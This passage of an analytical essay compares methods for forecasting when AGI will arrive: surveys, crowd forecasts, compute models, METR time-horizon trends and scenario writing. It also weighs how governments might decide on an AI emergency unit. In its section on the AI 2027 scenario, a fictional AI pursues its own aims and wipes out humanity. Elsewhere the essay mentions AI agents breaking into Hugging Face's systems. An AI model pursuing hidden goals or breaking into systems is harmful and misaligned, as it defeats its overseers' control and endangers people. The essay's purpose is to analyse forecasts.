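- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date, 2047.

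The 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which has an estimated 80 percent chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5 percent, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. These results are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

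The panel's experts also predicted that, by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Most of the progress that the experts expected over about eight months had appeared within three weeks. This is a reason to expect the panel's dates to move earlier, but it does not show that the 2050 date is wrong, because the experts could have underestimated programming agents and still be right that AI will struggle in other occupations.

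### Crowd forecasts

On Metaculus, anyone can register and make a forecast. For a question about a date, each participant spreads probability over the possible years, reads what others have written, and can change the forecast at any time. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight, and scores participants once the answer is known. The process is similar to the Millennium Project's Real-Time Delphi, but knowing they will be scored gives participants a reason to say what they believe.

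Scoring a forecast requires a precise definition of AGI. The stricter Metaculus question requires a single system that can pass a long and adversarial Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. A weaker version leaves out the robotics. These conditions are much easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but they may not match what people care about. For example, an AI that had taken over most office jobs would still not meet the stricter definition if it couldn't assemble the car.

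According to Sarma and colleagues, the crowd's forecasts for such questions fell from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even for questions that included robotics. They regard the similar movement in surveys, crowds and models as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. The methods are less independent than that, because Metaculus forecasters read the surveys and follow METR's charts, so they are partly reacting to the same evidence.

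### Models based on computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this kind. She wanted to know when somebody could afford the training run that would produce transformative AI. The model has four inputs:

1. The number of calculations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020.
2. The rate at which better algorithms reduce that number.
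3. The rate at which computing gets cheaper.
4. The amount that somebody would spend on one training run.

Together they give the probability that a large enough training run is affordable in each year. The first input was by far the most uncertain, because nobody had trained such a system. Cotra based her estimates partly on biology. These ranged from the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ calculations, to all the computation in the evolution of animals, roughly 10⁴¹. Her median forecast was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 two years later.

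An example with invented numbers shows why such a model can give a usable date despite this enormous range. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ calculations and AGI needs 10³¹ with today's algorithms. Each year, the computing power of the largest run grows fourfold, and better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of 2.5. The gap then shrinks tenfold each year and closes in four years. If AGI needs 10³⁵ calculations, the gap closes in eight years. An error by a factor of 10,000 therefore moves the date by only four years, as long as growth continues at this rate. But spending cannot keep rising fast enough to sustain that growth for long, so large requirements would delay AGI by more than this calculation suggests.

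Cotra's trends do not speed up as AI improves. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which AI gradually takes over research and other work, speeding up its own development even before it can do every task. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

Epoch AI tried to replace the biological guesses with measurements. Developers know fairly well how much better a language model predicts text when they train it with more computing power. Epoch AI used this relationship to estimate how much text a model could write before an expert judge could tell that it wasn't written by a person. A forecaster then chooses a length, such as that of a scientific paper, and calculates the computing power needed to train a model that can write that much undetected. The method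 assumes that a model able to imitate a good paper that well could also do the research, which is hard to test.

Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power generally have central estimates in the 2030s. They think the underlying trends are informative because hardware economics and investment drive them. But they want independent groups to test the models as adversarially as they would test climate models, and to compare their predictions with what happens.

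### Extending the trend in task length

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of success against the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits an exponential trend.

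In March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about 50 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found the same doubling time, 196 days, for the whole period. But recent growth was faster, at about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached 27 hours for the best public models.

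From these two numbers anyone can calculate when AI will reach a month of work, or 160 hours:

months needed = 3.6 × log₂(160 ÷ 27) = 3.6 × 2.57 ≈ 9.2

Counting from 20 November 2026, when METR published, that is late August 2027. The table shows what happens if the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Months needed | 160 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 9.2 | Late August 2027 |
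| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before | 8.5 | Early August 2027 |
| The true horizon is now half as long, 13.5 hours | 12.8 | December 2027 |
| The doubling time returns to seven months | 18.0 | May 2028 |

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) made a similar calculation in April using the older pace and also got 2028.

All of these dates assume that the trend continues and that METR can still measure it, which requires finding people to spend weeks on each task. They also assume that a 50 percent success rate is what matters, but a manager may not want to give a month-long project to a system that fails half the time. The calculation gives a date only for month-long software tasks with checkable results. Forecasting AGI this way also requires saying what time horizon corresponds to AGI, if any does.

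The second row matters little for a horizon of 160 hours but a great deal for longer ones. If every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the doublings take 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … months, a total that never exceeds 36 months. The horizon would become infinite in November 2029, whereas steady doublings would put it at about 14 years of full-time work. An infinite horizon would mean that the measure had stopped working, perhaps because AI could do any task of this kind that a person can. The two curves are less than a month apart in August 2027, so the data will not distinguish them for some time.

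A forecast from early 2026 shows how well this kind of extrapolation can work over a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes its author's prediction for the longest horizon at the end of 2026, which had a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. A month later, a new model had reached about 12 hours and the forecast looked too low. But METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the median, though METR had made the tasks harder in the meantime.

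Most critics accept that the benchmark results are improving quickly but doubt how much they show about ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that people read too much into the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easy to train AI on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards success.

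METR's results support this doubt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on work inside those companies. At 80 percent reliability, the horizons Naam derived from the models' test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI's performance on real work would be a year and a half behind the benchmark. A constant gap would delay the forecasts without changing their shape, but Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the delay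 would grow too. The company data are also an imperfect measure, since employees choose which tasks to give to AI and may not try the longest ones.

The pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes some of it to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which started from a small base. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of a company's computing power, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The commentary predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the November update showed no sign of one yet.

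### AI 2027 as a scenario forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents such trends as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over more and more of its research. Each generation of agents helps build the next, and Chinese spies steal one of them. In late 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is pursuing its own aims, and the company has to decide whether to keep using it.

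In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the suspect system because it fears losing its lead over China, and superintelligent AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops using that system and builds others that people can check more easily. These do what their makers intend, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's text for readability. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first and say they were not aiming for any particular outcome. The slowdown ending was harder to write because it had to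 reach a good result from a bad starting position.

Kokotajlo's team tried at each point to pick the most likely next step, which differs from how most foresight teams work. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, chose its uncertainties first and then wrote scenarios to cover them. The two endings of the Kokotajlo team's story share the same history until late 2027, so they are a set of scenarios only in a limited sense. Neither covers the possibility that AI agents improve more slowly than that history assumes.

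The date in the title, 2027, was the year the team considered most likely for AGI, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes that the team's medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 13 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029, 9 percent in 2030, 7 percent in 2031, and smaller chances in later years. 2027 is then the most likely year, but the chances through the end of 2030 add up to only 48 percent, so the median is in 2031.

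Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander said they kept the story's 2027 date because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. The team first explained the medians in a footnote, then moved the explanation to the foreword in November 2025 because many readers had taken the title as a firm prediction.

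### The conjunction objection

A detailed story comes true only if all of its parts do. Suppose *AI 2027* depended on five steps: agents automate programming, they then automate research, China steals a leading system, the next system has the wrong aims, and its developers notice. If each step has an 80 percent chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. The story would probably not come true, even though each step is likely. The real story has far more than five steps. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that added details tend to make a story more convincing, even though each one makes it less probable.

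The 33 percent figure assumes the steps are independent, which is unrealistic here. Agents that can automate programming are more likely to be able to automate research, and are more worth stealing. If the first step has an 80 percent chance and each later step has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 65 percent chance. If we know only that each step has an 80 percent chance, and not how the steps are related, the chance of the whole scenario could be anything from zero to 80 percent.

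The objection is also much weaker against the date than against the story. AGI could arrive in 2027 without any Chinese theft, and even if OpenBrain's real counterparts were organised quite differently. For example, the team has the government finance a project through a particular kind of defence contract, but admits in a note that it is not at all confident about this and chose something specific to be concrete. Such a detail makes the exact story extremely unlikely but doesn't affect when AGI arrives.

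Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that their scenario is only one of many possible futures. They call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a world war in 2027 would go, but note that the American military still finds it useful to simulate a war over Taiwan. Describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes change their minds about how likely something was. They invite critics to say publicly where they disagree, so that people can see years later who was right.

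This is a good defence of writing the scenario, and vague forecasts do let forecasters escape criticism. But it does not make the story more likely, and the team's claim to predictive accuracy should apply to the broad direction and pace of events. A policymaker who prepares for the theft of an AI system because *AI 2027* includes one needs a separate estimate of that risk.

### Grades and revisions

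The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions twice. In its second assessment, in August 2026, it found that progress was about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. It considered the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. It considered the section on mid-2026 less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its leading AI projects as it does in the story. OpenAI and Anthropic were also less secure than OpenBrain, and the public paid less attention to AI than the team had predicted.

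The team left the scenario's benchmark predictions for mid-2025 out of the assessment because it considered them too old. These included scores of 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer use, and 85 percent on a test of programming. The best agents of mid-2025 fell short of both. Leaving out old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace but not for judging the whole forecast. The team also had to decide what counted as a hit, so an outside grader would be more convincing.

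The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, partly because the team now expected AI to help less with research before that point. Some news reports exaggerated the change by comparing the new medians with the most likely year from the old forecast, and the team published a correction in January 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier.

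| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely, medians from 2028 to 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | Kokotajlo gives it a 50 percent chance before 2029 |
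| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters expect it in 2027 |

Since August, the team has also stated that its forecasts assume AI development proceeds as fast as technically possible. Government action that slowed AI down would therefore not prove the forecasts wrong, and readers who expect regulation have reason to use later dates.

The August model no longer relied on time horizons alone, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. The team added two other measures, company revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5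 × log₂19, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

All three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the inputs were largely his own estimates. Estimates of uplift, for instance, ranged from surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported a factor of 4 to a METR study that found only 1.04 to 1.2, and METR thought its figures were too low. The team admitted it might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views.

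Less than three months later, new estimates cast doubt on the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress at the company was about twice as fast as its historical rate, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the probability of this in their model had been less than 4 percent.

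They responded by trying several simpler methods, and by keeping only those runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate.

| What the method extends | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
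| The extra research speed from each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| The old model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

On this basis, the team gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In response, Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or slowdown.

The methods agree fairly well, but they should not count as five separate pieces of evidence, because most of them use information from one company, Anthropic. Outsiders also can't check the most important part of that information, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The model used by Lifland and colleagues is also a weak guide to the following year,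 because it had just made a large error that they had not yet explained. In August, Lifland was still adding time to his forecasts to allow for unknown errors in the model, but the next error called for earlier dates.

This team gives its milestone at least a 35 percent chance before 2028, while the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Definitions explain little of the gap, because the team's milestone is harder to reach than the panel's AGI. It requires AI to beat the top experts rather than a professional at the 90th percentile. Some of the gap comes from the team's assumption that nobody slows AI down, and some from the panel's condition that most of its members agree AGI exists. The panel also answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The rest is disagreement, mainly about whether faster AI research will soon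 produce AI that can do everybody else's work.

### AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, about what it thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China make a verified agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), called the scenario a wish list and a positive vision. In futures studies terms, it is a vision with a path leading to it, which most sets of AGI scenarios lack. It also describes a deliberate slowdown, which those sets rarely include.

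Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the plan from an interview with Kokotajlo. It has four principles:

- Governments buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself.
- Companies publish how they train their systems and what happens in their research clusters.
- Many companies and countries get access to AI close to the best.
- The signatories can undo the build-up of computing power, by destroying data centres built after the deal if it collapses.

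The last principle addresses a danger of a simple pause. If computing power kept growing during the pause and the agreement then failed, developers could race ahead with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Kokotajlo thinks verification looks feasible because about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which countries could declare and inspect.

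In this slowdown scenario, countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI already outperforms top experts. By 2032–33 the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year, far faster than in the British government's scenarios, even though nobody has built superintelligence. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend paid to every citizen.

Unlike most people who write about a future they want, the team estimates its probability, giving Plan A, or something similar, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happens, there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe.

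The plan also depends on the timeline forecasts. In the interview, Rodriguez and Kokotajlo discussed a president who decides to pursue the agreement in 2028 or 2029. Under the team's November forecast, a company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher before that president takes office.

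## Plausible scenarios and probability forecasts compared

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and governments have to make some decisions before anyone can know which forecast is right. One is whether to build an emergency AI response unit now. This might be a standing team of engineers, security specialists and lawyers who could work out what a dangerous AI system was doing, help contain it, and advise ministers. A foresight team and a group of forecasters could help with the decision in different ways.

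| | Scenario set | Probability forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What emergencies could the unit face, and would it cope? | How likely is such an emergency by 2030? |
| People consulted | Officials and specialists from several fields | AI researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasts, or anyone willing to be scored |
| How uncertainty is expressed | Several different stories, usually without probabilities | A probability, or a spread of probabilities over dates |
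| Can it be scored? | Rarely | Yes, once the outcome is known, if the question was precise |
| Use to the government | Designing the unit and testing its plans | Deciding whether the unit is worth its cost |

Somebody has to imagine an emergency before anyone can forecast it. The officials in RAND's role-play about a robot insurgency realised they needed better ways to identify an attacker. A forecaster asked only for the probability of AGI by 2030 would have had no reason to think about that. But a vivid scenario can also persuade a government to prepare for something that will almost certainly never happen.

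Choosing participants is difficult for both methods. Some scenario teams, like the one at the Centre for Future Generations, exclude people from AI companies, while forecasting groups more often select for knowledge of AI or past accuracy. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers usually lack forecasting skill, that good forecasters usually lack knowledge of AI, and that there is no evidence on how much weight to give each group. Few people in either group are likely to have run an emergency service, although those who have would know best how long it takes to set one up.

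### Are probabilities for AGI false precision?

People who prefer scenarios often argue roughly as follows:

1. AGI is unprecedented.
2. A probability means something only if it is based on similar cases in the past.
3. A probability for AGI is therefore false precision.
4. Plausible scenarios do not have this fault, so governments should use them instead.

Past data exists on some of the developments that lead to AGI, though AGI itself may be unprecedented. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific dates for AGI as weak ones. An AI emergency also doesn't have to involve AGI. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were well short of AGI by most definitions, and a government can count such incidents.

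The demand for similar past cases is too strict. Insurers cover the first launch of a new type of rocket, which has no record of its own. A probability can also express how strongly somebody believes something, and other people can criticise it without past cases. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI a 30 percent chance by 2030 and a 20 percent chance by 2035 has made a mistake, because if AGI arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2035.

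Past cases do provide a test of calibration, but the critics have a point about its limits. A forecaster can be well calibrated on precise questions about next year and badly calibrated on vague questions about 2040, and nobody can yet check anyone's record on AGI itself. The difference between 23 and 25 percent is therefore not meaningful. Forecasters can instead give a wide range, such as 10 to 40 percent, which reflects their uncertainty and may still be enough to settle a decision.

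The step from false precision to scenarios is the weakest, because scenario writers also judge likelihood when they decide which futures are plausible enough to write about. The Centre for Future Generations gave its scenarios no probabilities, but it had already discarded some combinations as implausible. Readers may never learn about the futures a scenario team dropped, which makes those judgments harder to dispute than a forecaster's estimate of 2 percent.

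The government's decision also implies a probability. If the unit costs 1 and could avert a loss of 20, a minister who compares costs with expected losses should refuse to build it only if the chance of averting that loss is below 5 percent. A minister who refuses because she considers any such estimate false precision is still acting as though the chance were that low.

She could fairly reply that the loss of 20 is no more certain than the probability. The unit needs a probability above 20 percent if it would avert a loss of only 5, but half a percent is enough if the loss is 200. Scenarios can help here because economists can use a detailed story about a failed power grid to estimate the loss.

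### Can scenarios rank actions without probabilities?

Many forecasters would make the opposite argument:

1. The value of an action depends on how likely the situations are in which it helps.
2. Scenario sets leave out how likely they are.
3. Scenario sets therefore cannot rank actions.

In the example of the unit, this is right when the unit is worth its cost, which requires 20*p* > 1, where *p* is the probability that the unit averts the loss. So *p* must exceed 5 percent. The cost and the probability must cover the same period, and the cost should include more than salaries. Sarma and colleagues warn that people easily underestimate the costs of preparing too much, because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. For example, a unit with the power to shut down data centres might discourage useful research.

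Here *p* is the probability that an emergency occurs and the unit prevents the damage, not the probability of AGI. According to *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks. If rapid progress had a 40 percent chance of causing an emergency of the kind the unit is for, and the unit had a 50 percent chance of preventing the damage, *p* would be 0.23 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4.6 percent, and the unit would narrowly fail the test. If the unit had a 60 percent chance of preventing the damage, *p* would be 5.5 percent and it would pass. The 23 percent is also approximate, because the panel had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress and had no option for a future that fitted none of them.

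The government needs a better estimate of *p* when credible estimates fall on both sides of 5 percent. If they run from 10 to 60 percent, a more precise estimate would not change the decision, because the unit is worth funding at any of these values.

It may not need a probability if the unit helps in every scenario. Suppose a general unit also costs 1 but can handle ordinary cyberattacks too. It averts losses of 1.5 without an AI emergency and 12 with one. A specialised unit averts 20 in an AI emergency and nothing otherwise. The table gives the net benefit of each, assuming for simplicity that the units always work.

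| Option | No AI emergency | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Specialised AI unit | −1 | +19 |
| General unit | +0.5 | +11 |

The general unit is better than nothing in both columns, so the government can prefer it to nothing without a forecast. But it needs a forecast to choose between the two units. The specialised unit has the higher expected benefit when 20*p* − 1 > 10.5*p* + 0.5, where *p* is now the chance of an emergency. This requires *p* to be above about 16 percent.

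Actions can also be ranked without probabilities. One rule is to choose the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are 0 for building nothing, −1 for the specialised unit and +0.5 for the general unit, so this rule selects the general unit. Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between an action's result and the best result in the same column. The largest regret is 19 for building nothing, 1.5 for the specialised unit and 8 for the general unit, so this rule selects the specialised unit.

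Scenarios can be used to rank actions, but the ranking depends on a rule that the scenarios do not supply. Even a measure that helps in every scenario may not deserve the money, since flood defences might also help in every scenario and help more. The ranking also covers only the scenarios that somebody wrote. A unit with the power to shut down computers will look safer than it is if the set leaves out a future in which a government uses it against its critics.

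Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems and tracking their capabilities. The general unit would belong on this list. They also acknowledge that people can use the fear of being unprepared to justify almost any amount of spending, which is a good reason to ask what a unit would do in a year without emergencies.

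### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If the decision depends on a probability, the government has to know whose to trust. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about human extinction, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a tournament that also gave people an incentive to persuade each other.

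The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median specialist gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the tournament offered money for being persuasive.

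Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, were puzzled that participants seemed to learn little from four months of discussion, since people carefully weighing evidence should have learned something from others doing the same. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

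Forecasters could also produce this pattern without any bias if they think AI will be safe until it surpasses people, and then very dangerous.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants gave more ordinary reasons for the stalemate. They had argued in writing, often waited more than a week for a reply, and hardly knew their mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

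The specialists were also not typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people are concerned about human extinction, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Very small probabilities are hard to elicit from anyone. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds rather than percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. Specialists and superforecasters are presumably less affected by the wording, but nobody had tested how much less.

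Waiting until 2100 would not settle the dispute. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, notes that humanity's survival would be little evidence for a 0.4 percent chance of extinction from AI over a 3 percent chance. The lower forecast implies a 99.6 percent chance of survival, and the higher one implies 97 percent. Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible would be only 50.7 percent confident in the lower one after seeing humanity survive.

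### How the near-term forecasts did

The tournament also included questions about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened in AI.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
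|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred. Forecasts are often scored by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the specialists' 8.6 percent scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3 percent scores 0.95.

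The specialists' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four questions. The ratios between the two columns multiply to about 65, so if the questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely on the specialists' view as on the superforecasters'. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

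Specialists also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. For example, their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions on which they could be compared. Accuracy on the short-term questions was not clearly related to forecasters' estimates of long-term risk, so a government cannot simply adopt the risk estimates of whoever scored best.

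The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. A government that wants warning of an emergency cares most about the cases where these rules fail.

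In a question that is still open, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Specialists gave 9 percent and superforecasters 1 percent. If the specialised unit were certain to avert a loss of 20 once AGI existed, and useless before that, the specialists' estimate would justify building it but the superforecasters' would not.

Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. They were also almost exactly right about a test of AI research tasks, but underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

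The forecasters were less accurate about effects outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. Some had doubted that AI could give much help to people without expertise. An emergency unit would care more about this question than about the mathematics scores.

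These problems seem to be specific to AI, or at least unusually bad there. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that across about a million resolved questions, the forecasts of four platforms generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly in which techniques that work elsewhere fail. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, by the end of the year. A proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

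A government could reasonably use somewhat earlier dates than forecasters give. But it should not assume that forecasters always err in the same direction. Most of these misses were about tests and mathematics, and the people surveyed for 2025 expected more public concern about AI than there was.

### Is AGI always 15 to 25 years away?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, which gives some support to the popular joke that AGI is always about twenty years away. Such a forecast would be convenient for the forecaster, because it is soon enough to attract attention but too distant to cause much embarrassment if it proves wrong. Sarma and colleagues quote Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

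The data are too weak to show that forecasters follow such a rule. The 95 predictions were a collection of public statements rather than a sample of experts, and people who expect AGI in 150 years seldom write about it. Many of the statements were also vague, so somebody had to turn each into a single date. Many of the forecasters had probably influenced each other, as in the similar collection that Muehlhauser examined. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions also fell outside the interval.

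Some individuals' forecasts fit the claim. I. J. Good, for example, first predicted an intelligent machine 16 years ahead and later predicted one 24 years ahead. The larger studies fit less well. Their median dates were 26 years ahead in RAND's 1964 study, 31 in the 2009 survey of AGI researchers, 38 in the 2022 survey of AI researchers and 24 in the 2023 one. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also gave a date 24 years ahead, assuming that AGI comes this century. Two of these five dates are between 15 and 25 years ahead, and they concern different milestones.

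Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of AGI moved 13 years earlier. If AGI always stayed equally far away, the date would move one year later every year. The old predictions are a good reason to distrust a confident date, but they do not show that AGI is far off. People who repeatedly expect something too soon will eventually be right if it is possible and someone keeps working on it.

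### Why scenario sets are rarely scored

Researchers cannot score a scenario set as they score forecasts, because it gives no probabilities to compare with the outcome. In most sets, the scenarios also overlap or leave gaps. If AI stalled for two years and then accelerated during a trade war, parts of several scenarios would have come true. Scoring would require scenarios that are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and those would probably be less useful for discussion.

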